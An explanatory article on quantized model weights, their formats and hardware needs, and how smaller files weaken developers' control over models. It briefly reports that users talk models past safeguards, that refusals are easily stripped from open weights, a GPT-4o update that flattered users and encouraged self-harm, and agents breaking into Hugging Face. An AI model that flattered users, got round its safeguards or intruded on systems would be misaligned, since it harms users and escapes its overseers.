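# Quantized model weights and hardware portability: running and fine-tuning reduced-precision models on different GPUs, and what that means for controlling them

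## What model weights are, and what it means to control a model

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network acquires in training. Together with the network's architecture, which fixes the operations and their order, they determine what the network computes. Quantization means storing these numbers in fewer bits, by rounding each to one of a small set of allowed values, so the model takes up less memory and runs on smaller, cheaper and more varied hardware. Engineers adopted it to save memory and money, but it also matters for governance, because millions of people could run a model that works on a desktop computer, far more than could run one that needs a data center.

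### Weights, training and inference

On disk, a language model consists of a large file of weights and a much smaller program. The program cuts the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token to a list of numbers, and multiplies these lists by the weights in layer after layer. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one. The weight file contains only numbers, often many billions of them, and no rules or sentences.

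Training produces those numbers. The program predicts the next token in a vast body of text, compares its prediction with the token that followed, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. During inference, when the finished model is used, the weights stay fixed and only the text changes. Fine-tuning resumes training on a smaller, more specific dataset, for instance to add a language or to make the model refuse harmful requests. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, noted in a 2024 report on open weights that fine-tuning takes much less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. Anyone with the weights and a suitable machine can do it.

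The size of the file depends on the number of weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, a billion weights take two gigabytes. Meta's Llama 3 comes in versions with 8 billion weights (16 GB) and 70 billion weights (140 GB), and the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3 would take 350 GB.

### What a GPU contributes

Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Three properties of a GPU matter here. Memory capacity is how much data it holds, memory bandwidth is how fast it can move that data to its arithmetic units, and arithmetic speed is how many operations those units complete per second, usually in trillions (TFLOPS). A hardware review by Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, gives these figures for common data-center chips, with rough market prices:

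| GPU | Memory | Bandwidth | 16-bit arithmetic | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 312 TFLOPS | $10,000–15,000 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | about 990 TFLOPS | $25,000–30,000 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | about 990 TFLOPS | $30,000–35,000 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | about 2,250 TFLOPS | $30,000–40,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s | 1,307 TFLOPS | $15,000–20,000 |

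NVIDIA advertises an arithmetic speed of 1,979 TFLOPS for the H200, twice the figure in the table, because vendors' headline figures typically assume that half the weights are zero, in a regular pattern. The MI300X reached only about 620 of its 1,307 TFLOPS in an independent test that Patel and Singh cite. They attribute the shortfall to AMD's less mature software.

The first requirement is enough GPU memory to hold the weights, because the program uses them again for every token. If they do not fit, the operator has to spread them over several GPUs or keep some in slower memory, which makes the model run more slowly. The weights of the 70-billion-weight Llama fill 140 of the 141 GB on a single H200. The program also stores intermediate results for all the text so far in a key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. At about 4,000 tokens of text this cache takes 1.3 GB, and the weights and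 cache together no longer fit. An MI300X has room for the weights and even for the 42.9 GB cache of a 128,000-token text.

Bandwidth then sets the pace. For a single user, the usual estimate of the time per token is

time per token ≈ (weights + cache) / bandwidth

which for the same model on an MI300X gives 141.3 GB / 5.3 TB/s, or about 27 milliseconds, some 37 tokens a second. The arithmetic is trivial by comparison: one multiplication and one addition per weight make 140 billion operations, and at its rated speed the chip finishes them in about a tenth of a millisecond. It spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

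Real chips fall short of this estimate, and the expensive ones fall furthest short. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements on four NVIDIA GPUs, using three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and one user at a time. The L4 achieved about 81% of its 300 GB/s memory bandwidth, while the H100 achieved only 27% of its 3,350 GB/s. The H100 therefore delivered less than four times the L4's bandwidth, although its specified bandwidth is eleven times as high. For a person running a small model alone, cheaper hardware is less of a disadvantage than the specifications suggest.

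With many users the balance reverses, because one pass through the weights can serve all of them. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) gives costs for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. An eight-GPU machine that costs about $350,000 and serves about sixteen people produces a million tokens for about $21, while a 96-GPU cluster with thousands of users does so for $0.26. Yuan and Long argue for a rival chip that favors memory over arithmetic, so they have a reason to stress how wasteful small GPU installations are. But the mechanism is not in dispute, and it gives large hosts a cost advantage that does not depend on secrecy or law.

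DeepSeek-R1 also shows why memory capacity is the harder limit. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which selects only 37 billion of its weights to use for each token. This reduces the computation per token, but all the weights have to stay in memory because any of them may be needed for the next token. At 16 bits they would take 1,342 GB, the memory of seventeen H100s, while a gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has 32 GB.

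### Number formats

How much memory a weight takes depends on how the file writes it down. The standard way is a floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, several exponent bits hold the power of two, and the remaining fraction bits say where the number lies between that power and the next:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + fraction / 2^m)

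Here m is the number of fraction bits, and the bias is a constant that allows negative powers. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer steps within it. The main formats for language models are FP32, which has 32 bits, and FP16 and BF16, which have 16 bits each. BF16, which Google introduced for its own AI chips, is FP32 with most of the fraction cut off.

| Format | Exponent / fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Next number above 1 | One third becomes | 70 billion weights |
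|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.00000012 | 0.33333334 | 280 GB |
| FP16 | 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.000977 | 0.333252 | 140 GB |
| BF16 | 8 / 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.007812 | 0.333984 | 140 GB |

BF16's rounding error for one third is thus eight times that of FP16, but BF16 became the standard for training. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. The corrections that training computes are often so small that FP16 rounds them to zero. Engineers can prevent this by multiplying the model's error by a large factor before computing the corrections, then dividing the corrections by that factor, but all the machines in a cluster must use the same factor. BF16 has the same range as FP32, which makes this scaling unnecessary.

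Ordinary fine-tuning needs much more hardware than running a model, partly because BF16 is too coarse to record small changes to the weights. Just above 1, BF16 values are 0.0078 apart, so adding a correction of 0.001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing, however often training repeats it. The usual remedy, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as standard practice, is to compute in BF16 and add up the corrections in an FP32 copy of the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, the two copies together take 420 GB, three times what inference needs, and storing the corrections takes further memory.

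Inference is less sensitive to reduced precision. Qi and colleagues tested a model of 1.5 billion weights on the questions from two mathematics contests, with 32 attempts at each question. On one contest it scored 50.4 in BF16, 50.6 in FP16 and 51.5 in FP32. On the other it scored 22.6, 20.1 and 22.3, respectively. When the model was allowed more tokens, FP32 scored lowest on the second contest. One small model and two contests do not prove much, but halving the bits from 32 to 16 caused no consistent loss. People quantize models because they suspect that even fewer bits can be enough.

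The same experiments also showed that when two programs run identical weights in BF16, they round differently because they perform operations in different orders, and their probabilities drift apart as the text gets longer. The gap is smaller in FP16. Identical files can therefore produce different outputs, which complicates any attempt to recognize a model by what it writes.

### Four meanings of control

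Controlling a model can mean any of four things: deciding who may use it (access), keeping its weights out of other hands (secrecy), knowing where copies run (location), and being able to change or withdraw a copy already in use (recall). A developer can easily lose one of these and keep another. If someone steals the weights, for example, the developer loses secrecy but still decides who may use the official service.

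How many of these powers a developer keeps depends mainly on how it releases the model. The weights of a closed model stay on machines run by the developer or its chosen hosts, and users send text to a service and get text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. To meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, a model must also come with an account of its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none met this requirement.

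The provider of a closed model controls access through accounts, so it can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and shut people out. Anthropic shut out customers it found using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could see this use because the models ran on a system it oversaw, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Beijing group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, observe that an open release reaches casual users, skilled programmers and well-funded organizations all at once, with no way to admit some and exclude others. But serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues place the risk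 of misuse at the frontier mainly with well-resourced actors. They add that a capable team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. People who download that version still need a machine that can hold it.

A closed model's weights stay secret as long as the servers holding them are secure. The developer can publish them later but cannot make them secret again. A developer can delay publication, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. The company first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered it as a service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

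The provider of a closed model knows where it runs, though it has only a limited view of what customers do with the answers. Nobody knows where all the copies of downloaded weights run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that users download OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b from the site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A download count doesn't show how many working copies exist or where they are, and some copies never pass through a download site. The French company Mistral, for example, once released a model through BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files directly to one another. The NTIA noted, however, that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where the operator can receive a legal demand to take them down.

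A developer can recall a model it hosts but not one whose weights it has released, and Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because deleting the official file leaves every existing copy working, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Anyone who holds a copy can change it, including by removing its safeguards. Filters that a host places around a model are not in the weight file. When Mistral released the trillion-weight Large 4, it said that protections in its own service do not carry over to copies that others host, according to the Russian-language news item *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*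 (2026). Refusals trained into the weights do carry over, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges them much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

Developers can lose control of closed models too. Users talk them into forbidden answers, and Tse and colleagues point out that some providers' fine-tuning services have let customers override safeguards. A developer's loss of control does not always harm the public, however. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards of closed models misclassified the work as an attack. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, cited the needs of such defenders in a letter against prohibiting open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he thought open weights were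 at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

The dispute is pressing because open models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Mozilla, and companies that once held back are now releasing their own. Amazon, for example, unveiled its first open-weight model in late 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. A downloadable file may soon do whatever a closed service can do today, and the practical limit on its use will then be the hardware it needs.

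Quantization can weaken those of the four powers that depend on models being large and tied to scarce machines. Recall seems to depend little on size, because nobody can call back a downloaded file, whether it takes up 16 GB or 1,342 GB. Access and location depend more on it, because a model that fills a rack of GPUs has few possible operators, most of them in data centers with a physical address. Secrecy may lie in between, since a smaller file is easier to steal but the server's security stays the same. Size still matters after quantization. Yuan and Long estimate that DeepSeek-R1 needs about 400 GB even at four bits per weight, and Apple's Mac Studio, a popular machine for running models at home, now offers at most 96 GB of memory. But the four-bit version fits on one eight-GPU machine, while the 16-bit version would have needed three.

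## How weights are quantized, and how small they become

A 4-bit code can take only sixteen values, compared with up to 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Sixteen values would be far too few for all the weights in a model to share, so quantization software first divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale, a number that stretches or shrinks the sixteen values to fit the weights in that block.

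### Rounding in blocks

The simplest method divides each weight w by the scale s of its block and rounds the result to a whole number. This number is the code that goes into the file. When the model runs, the software multiplies the code by the scale to get an approximate weight back:

code = round(w / s)

approximate weight = s × code

Four bits can hold the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.12, −0.40, 0.33 and 0.70. A scale of 0.1 maps the largest weight to 7, and dividing each weight by that scale and rounding gives the codes 1, −4, 3 and 7. Multiplying the codes by 0.1, which is called dequantization, gives 0.1, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. The first weight is now off by 0.02 and the third by 0.03. The file does not store these errors, so dequantization cannot undo the rounding.

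If the weight 0.70 were 7.0 instead, the scale would have to rise to 1 for that weight to get the code 7. The other three weights, divided by 1, would all round to 0, so a single outlier (a weight much larger than its neighbors) would erase the rest of the block. Keeping the scale at 0.1 would preserve the other weights, but the code 7 would then stand for 0.7, a tenth of the outlier's actual value.

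Engineers keep blocks small so that an outlier can spoil only a few other weights. Small blocks help even where there are no outliers, for a reason that follows from the usual approximation of the rounding error, which Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, sets out. If a is the largest absolute weight that the b-bit codes have to cover, the allowed values lie a step Δ apart, and the errors spread evenly over one step:

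Δ ≈ 2a / (2^b − 1)

average squared error ≈ Δ² / 12

An extra bit halves the step, which quarters the squared error. A smaller block also shrinks the step, by lowering a. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the largest of 32 typically lies about 2.4 standard deviations from zero, and the largest of the 17 million weights in one big matrix about 5.5. Giving every 32 weights their own scale, instead of using one scale for the whole matrix, therefore cuts the squared error about fivefold, more than an extra bit does.

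The scales take up space of their own. llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers as well as on GPUs, has a basic 4-bit format called Q4_0 with 32 weights to a block. Each block consists of a 16-bit scale (2 bytes) and 32 codes, two to a byte (16 bytes). That makes 18 bytes, or 18 × 8 / 32 = 4.5 bits per weight. The layout is public, and other programs can use it: Modular's *Q4_0Encoding* documents the same 18 bytes for a different company's software. For codes of B bits and a 16-bit scale for every G weights, Gao (2026), in *CubicQuant*, gives the general formula:

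bits per weight = B + 16/G

Four-bit weights take up 4.125 bits each when quantized in blocks of 128, and 5 bits each in blocks of 16. Shrinking the blocks further would soon take more space than the benefit justifies.

Newer llama.cpp formats, the K-quants, reduce this overhead by quantizing the scales as well. Q4_K divides a group of 256 weights into eight blocks of 32. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, which shifts all its allowed values up or down to suit weights that are not centered on zero. Two 16-bit numbers, shared by the whole group, convert the 6-bit scales and offsets to their actual values. The total is again 4.5 bits per weight. The older Q4_1 needs 5 because it stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for each block.

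None of this requires training. Kurt made thirteen quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a server's ordinary processors by repeating one short command and changing only the name of the format. Hugging Face also hosts a web page that does the conversion, so users don't have to install anything. Once a developer publishes 16-bit weights, almost anyone can therefore make 4-bit versions.

### Four-bit number formats

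Q4_0 and Q4_K space their allowed values evenly, but trained networks have many weights near zero and few large ones. Several other formats place more of their values near zero.

MXFP4, a 4-bit format, is a joint standard of AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, so it is unusually portable across rival companies' chips. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) defines each element as a floating-point number with one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. The possible values are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Thirty-two elements share an 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits.

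The scale in MXFP4 has to be a power of two. The standard procedure takes the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest weight and divides it by 4, the largest power of two among the allowed values. For the block whose largest weight is 0.70, this gives 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. Multiplying by a power of two takes very little computation because it changes only the exponent, but the scale can fit the block's weights poorly. If the largest weight were 0.99, the scale would still be 0.125, and the highest value available would be 6 × 0.125 = 0.75, almost a quarter too low.

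NVIDIA's own format, NVFP4, addresses this weakness. It keeps the same sixteen codes but cuts the block to 16 weights and makes the scale an 8-bit floating-point number with three fraction bits, according to the company's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). A further 32-bit scale for the whole matrix keeps the block scales within range. The largest weight in each block is then scaled very close to the highest value the codes can represent, so at least one weight in sixteen has nearly 8-bit accuracy. The format uses 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per weight, plus a negligible amount for the 32-bit scale.

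NF4, which comes from the fine-tuning method QLoRA, places its sixteen values according to the normal distribution, so that each code covers a roughly equal share of the weights. Each block of 64 weights shares one scale. With 32-bit scales, the total would be 4.5 bits per weight, but QLoRA also quantizes the scales to 8 bits and adds one 32-bit number for every 256 of them. This reduces the total to 4 + 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256), or about 4.13 bits per weight.

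The same four weights come back from each format with different errors:

| Format | Scale | 0.12 | −0.40 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit whole numbers | 0.1 | 0.100 | −0.400 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| MXFP4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0.375 | 0.750 |
| NVFP4 | about 0.117 | 0.117 | −0.350 | 0.350 | 0.700 |
| NF4 | 0.7 | 0.113 | −0.368 | 0.308 | 0.700 |

Whole numbers do best here only because the four weights happen to lie near multiples of 0.1. For real models, the best set of allowed values depends on the number of bits. In *SHq*, Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026) compared sets on five models with 3 to 35 billion weights, using KL divergence to measure how far the quantized model's next-token probabilities were from the original's. Among the fixed sets, the one based on the normal distribution did best at four and five bits, while evenly spaced whole numbers did best in half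 of the tests at six bits.

Helcig and colleagues also propose their own set, which software can tune to each model. At 4.5 bits per weight, its divergence was 41 to 67% lower than that of NVFP4. Much of the gain came from a better search for the scales. Average accuracy on test questions rose by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, so although 4-bit formats can still be improved, users may hardly notice the difference.

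Gao fits a separate curve of allowed values to each block. On artificial values with a normal distribution, the curve reduced the typical error at four bits by 13% compared with even spacing. But it needs 64 bits of extra data per block, where a plain scale needs 16, so with blocks of 128 weights it takes 4.5 bits per weight instead of 4.125. An extra bit per weight halves the typical error, so using the additional 0.375 bits for more evenly spaced values should reduce it by about 23%, which is more than the curve achieved. The curve does better than that on values with more outliers, where it reduced the error by 28%. Gao has not yet tested how the method affects a model's abilities.

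The table shows how much storage each of the main formats needs, and how large a model with 70 billion weights would be if every weight used that format.

| Format | Weights per scale | Stored in addition to the codes | Bits per weight | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 32 | 16-bit scale | 8.5 | 74 GB |
| Q6_K | 16 | 8-bit scale; 16 bits per 256 weights | 6.56 | 57 GB |
| Q4_0 | 32 | 16-bit scale | 4.5 | 39 GB |
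| Q4_K | 32 | 6-bit scale and offset; 32 bits per 256 weights | 4.5 | 39 GB |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 8-bit scale; 32 bits per matrix | 4.5 | 39 GB |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 8-bit scale | 4.25 | 37 GB |
| NF4 | 64 | 8-bit scale; 32 bits per 256 scales | 4.13 | 36 GB |
| Q3_K | 16 | 6-bit scale; 16 bits per 256 weights | 3.44 | 30 GB |
| Q2_K | 16 | 4-bit scale and offset; 32 bits per 256 weights | 2.63 | 23 GB |

### Rounding with the output in mind

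A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, so an error in a weight matters only as far as it changes the result. Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value ignores the inputs. Methods that account for them run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and record the inputs each layer receives.

GPTQ, one of the most widely used, works on one layer at a time. If W is the layer's matrix of weights and X holds the recorded inputs, GPTQ looks for a matrix Ŵ of allowed values that minimizes

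‖WX − ŴX‖²

the squared change in the layer's output. Trying all combinations is out of the question, so GPTQ rounds the weights in order and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to make up for the error so far. After it has rounded weight q of a row, it changes each remaining weight j of that row as follows:

w_j ← w_j − (w_q − ŵ_q) × [H⁻¹]_jq / [H⁻¹]_qq, where H = XXᵀ

The matrix H shows which inputs tend to rise and fall together, and the software uses its inverse, H⁻¹, to work out how well a change in one weight can compensate for an error in another.

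For example, suppose two weights of 0.34 have inputs that are almost always equal, so that only the sum of the weights, 0.68, affects the output. With a scale of 0.1, ordinary rounding turns both into 0.3, and the sum drops to 0.6. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.38 and rounds to 0.4. The sum is now 0.7, which reduces the error in the output from 0.08 to 0.02, even though the second weight is further from its original value and the total error in the weights has grown.

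Some input channels carry much larger numbers than others, so AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) tries to preserve the weights that multiply them more accurately. Storing those weights at 16 bits would help, but mixing formats within one matrix slows the hardware down. AWQ instead multiplies the weights by a factor before rounding and divides the corresponding inputs by the same factor. The two changes cancel, except that each weight's rounding error now multiplies a smaller input and so adds less error to the output.

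In the first block above, for instance, doubling 0.33 gives 0.66. This is still below 0.70, so the scale stays at 0.1, the code becomes 7 and the stored weight 0.7. With its input halved, the weight acts like 0.35, which is off by 0.02 instead of 0.03. On average, a factor of 2 halves the error. A factor that is too large would make the weight the largest in its block and raise the scale for its neighbors. AWQ therefore searches for the factors f, one per channel, that minimize

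‖Q(W · diag(f)) · diag(f)⁻¹ · X − WX‖²

where Q stands for rounding and diag(f) multiplies each channel by its factor. To keep the search short, it sets every factor to the average size of the channel's inputs raised to a common power α, and tries values of α between 0 and 1.

llama.cpp has a simpler option, the importance matrix, which gives more weight to errors where the recorded inputs are large. The documentation highly recommends it. All these methods depend on the calibration data, however. If nobody included Korean text or computer code in the sample, the software may economize on the very weights that matter most for Korean or for programming.

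Software can also spread outliers out before rounding. A Hadamard transform replaces a group of numbers with sums of those numbers, using varying plus and minus signs. Applied to the block 0.12, −0.40, 0.33 and 7.0, it gives roughly 3.53, −3.08, −3.81 and 3.60. The largest magnitude falls from 7.0 to 3.81, so the scale can fall from 1 to 0.54. If the software transforms the inputs in the same way, the result of the multiplication does not change. NVIDIA uses this transform in 4-bit training, for one of the three matrix multiplications in each layer.

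Helcig and colleagues point out that a good result for each layer does not guarantee a good result for the whole model. A later layer may amplify one error but be unaffected by another of the same size. They therefore tune their allowed values using the model's final probabilities, which is feasible because they only have to choose two numbers. GPTQ has to round billions of weights, so it is limited to optimizing the output of single layers.

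### Training that anticipates rounding

Everything described so far is post-training quantization, in which the developer trains the model at 16 bits or more and someone rounds the weights afterwards. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in the training. The program still applies corrections to a high-precision copy of the weights, as in ordinary training, but it predicts the next token with a rounded version of that copy.

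Rounding makes this training harder because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its code the same, so the change appears to have no effect. The standard solution is to compute the corrections as if the weights had not been rounded. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.349 has the code 3. Small corrections add up in the high-precision copy until the weight passes 0.35 and its code changes to 4. Meanwhile, the other weights adapt to the errors that rounding causes. After training, the developer discards the high-precision copy and publishes the codes.

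Training can also use 4-bit arithmetic simply to save time. NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Its prediction error on new text stayed within about 1.5% of a matching 8-bit model's, and it scored 62.58% on the MMLU-Pro test, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model. But NVIDIA kept the main copy of the weights in FP32 throughout, left 16% of the large matrices in BF16, and ran the tests in BF16. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* therefore provides evidence that 4-bit arithmetic can train a good model, but little evidence of how well a 4-bit file would perform. When NVIDIA used FP4 for every large matrix, training broke down, mainly because the last layers needed more precision.

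Developers have released several prominent open-weight models in low precision from the start. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 largely in 8-bit floating-point numbers and published them in that format, so the official R1 takes up about half the space of a 16-bit version. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with more than 90% of its weights in MXFP4. Its 117 billion weights fit on one 80 GB GPU but would need 234 GB at 16 bits. In November 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, most of them stored as 4-bit whole numbers after quantization-aware training. DeepSeek also used 4-bit floating-point numbers in training DeepSeek-V4, according to Modal, a cloud-computing company.

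For most of their history, 4-bit files were copies that hobbyists made of a better 16-bit original, so running a model at its best required hardware that could handle 16 bits. gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking have no better original, because the developer trained, tested and released the small version itself. Converting such a model to a different format can reduce its accuracy. According to llama.cpp's documentation, quantizing weights a second time can severely reduce quality compared with quantizing from 16 or 32 bits.

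### The smallest possible error

Information theory sets a limit on what any method of rounding can achieve. Suppose that the weights are independent of one another and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance σ², and that a file has R bits per weight to spend. The average squared error D then cannot be lower than

D = σ² × 2^(−2R)

This is the rate-distortion bound. It has the following values, with the corresponding file sizes:

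| Bits per weight | Smallest squared error, as share of variance | 70 billion weights | One trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0015% | 70 GB | 1 TB |
| 4.5 | 0.20% | 39 GB | 0.56 TB |
| 4 | 0.39% | 35 GB | 0.5 TB |
| 2 | 6.25% | 17.5 GB | 0.25 TB |
| 1 | 25% | 8.75 GB | 125 GB |
| 0.1 | 87% | 0.9 GB | 12.5 GB |

No method that rounds weights one at a time can reach the bound. At one bit per weight, the best such method stores each weight's sign and restores the weight as plus or minus 0.8 standard deviations, the average distance from zero. This leaves an error of 36% of the variance, compared with 25% at the bound. Getting closer requires codes that each stand for a pattern of several weights, and several of llama.cpp's smallest formats use them. Such codes can also use less than one bit per weight. At 0.1 bits per weight, for example, one bit has to describe ten weights.

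The bound also limits how much 4-bit formats can improve. By Kurt's approximation, Q4_0's squared error on normally distributed weights is about 0.9% of their variance, more than four times the minimum for its 4.5 bits per weight. A perfect code would reach the same error with about 3.4 bits per weight, making the file about a quarter smaller, but unpacking it would probably take much longer.

The bound assumes that weights are independent and normally distributed. Helcig and colleagues found that once each weight is divided by the largest in its block, the weights of all layers have nearly the same, roughly normal distribution. Without this step there are more extreme values, because some blocks have much larger weights than others. Independence is more doubtful, since training adjusts all the weights together. Both departures make the weights easier to compress, because independent normal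 values are the hardest to compress for a given variance. A code that exploits patterns in real weights could therefore do better than the bound.

More importantly, the bound concerns the error in the weights, but a model's abilities depend on what the weights compute. In the GPTQ example, the error in the weights grew while the error in the output shrank. A more extreme example is shuffling the neurons within a layer and moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it. The network computes exactly what it did before, but the squared error between the old and new weights, compared position by position, is about 200% of the variance. Conversely, NVIDIA's failed training runs suggest that modest errors in a few sensitive layers can do great damage.

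At 0.1 bits per weight, then, a file cannot hold anything close to a faithful copy of the weights. The bound doesn't rule out fitting a useful model into the same space, for example by training a much smaller network to imitate the large one. Estimates of how far a thief could compress stolen weights therefore need to distinguish copying the weights from preserving the model's abilities. Experiments are needed to measure how much ability survives at a given number of bits.

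### File sizes in practice

Apart from a small amount of metadata, the size of a file is easy to calculate:

size in GB = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

At 4.5 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 GB to 39 GB, and one with a trillion shrinks from 2 TB to 0.56 TB.

Real files tend to be somewhat larger, because the software stores some matrices with more bits. The most popular mixture in llama.cpp, Q4_K_M, is based on the 4.5-bit Q4_K but averages 4.89 bits in Llama 3.1 8B. llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation lists these sizes for the Llama 3.1 family, where the original files use 32 bits per weight:

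| Model | At 32 bits | At 16 bits | Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 GB | 16.1 GB | 4.9 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 280.9 GB | 140.5 GB | 43.1 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,625.1 GB | 812.6 GB | 249.1 GB |

The gap between nominal and actual size is wider for the lowest-bit formats. IQ1_S nominally takes 1.56 bits per weight, according to the Debian Linux manual page for the tool. In practice it averages 2.0 bits in the 8-billion-weight model. The resulting file is 2 GB, an eighth of the 16-bit size, but the model loses much more accuracy than it does at four bits.

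Shrinking the file also makes the model run faster, because the chip has less to read for each token. In llama.cpp's measurements, the 8-billion-weight model produced 29 tokens per second at 16 bits and 72 in Q4_K_M. The file shrank to less than a third of its size, but the speed rose only about two and a half times, partly because unpacking the codes takes time.

At 4.5 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 39 GB and no longer needs a data-center GPU. It is too large for one 32 GB RTX 5090, but two of these cards or a 96 GB Mac Studio can hold it with room for a long text. At 3.44 bits, the weights take up 30 GB and fit on one RTX 5090, with little room left for the key-value cache. Nearly all private users still cannot run a model with a trillion weights, which fills 25 H100s at 16 bits and needs eight, or one standard server, at 4.5 bits.

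## How a quantized file is loaded on different hardware: specifications, code and porting reports

Running a quantized model requires enough memory and a program that finds each matrix in the file, moves it into the chip's memory and supplies kernels. A kernel is a small program, written for one type of chip, that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication. Many chips have no circuits that multiply low-bit codes directly, so their kernels have to work around this. The same file can be used on many chips, but each type needs its own kernels, and most of the work of moving a model to new hardware goes into them.

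### What the files contain

People who run models on their own computers mostly download them as GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp uses. Its specification is ggml's *gguf.md*, which comes from the library of mathematical operations underneath llama.cpp. A GGUF file has four parts:

- a header with the letters GGUF, a version number, and the number of matrices and metadata entries
- the metadata, which include the name of the model's architecture and its vocabulary of tokens
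- a table with the name, dimensions, number format and position of each matrix
- the weights themselves

The table makes it easy to find any weight. In Q4_0, which packs each block of 32 weights into 18 bytes, a row of 4,096 weights has 128 blocks and takes 2,304 bytes. A matrix with 4,096 of these rows takes 9.4 MB. To skip the first thousand rows, a program jumps 2,304,000 bytes past the matrix's starting position, which the table lists.

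A GGUF file contains no instructions for using the weights. Its metadata name the architecture, and llama.cpp has separate code for each architecture it supports. If a developer invents a new architecture, the file can't be run on any chip until someone adds code for it. A smaller gap, according to ggml, is that no field records the order in which a file stores the bytes of each number, although GGUF allows both the usual order and the reverse order used by a few computers.

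Developers usually publish their original weights in another format, safetensors. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes a simpler layout, with eight bytes that give the length of the header, a header in readable text that lists each matrix's number format, shape and position, and then the weights without gaps. The architecture's settings and the vocabulary are normally in separate files. Safetensors replaced pickle, a format whose files can run any code their creator chose when a user opens them. A safetensors file has no executable content, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* adds that it moves easily between PyTorch, TensorFlow and Flax, three programs for building models. Very small number formats can cause problems because the safetensors library stops with an error if a read would start in the middle of a byte.

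Neither format ties a file to a machine, a user or a license. GGUF has optional text fields for the author, the license and the person who quantized the model. Anyone can edit or delete these without changing the weights or how the model runs. Safetensors has only a free-form metadata space that could hold the same information. A developer could encrypt a file and give approved users a program to decrypt it. Control would then depend on that program, because anyone who obtained the decrypted weights could save them as an ordinary GGUF file.

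### From disk to the first token

llama.cpp normally begins by mapping the file into memory. The operating system gives the file's contents a range of memory addresses and fetches each part from disk when the program first uses it. To make this work without conversion, GGUF starts every matrix at a multiple of 32 bytes, unless the metadata set another value. An ordinary processor can then compute with the weights where they are.

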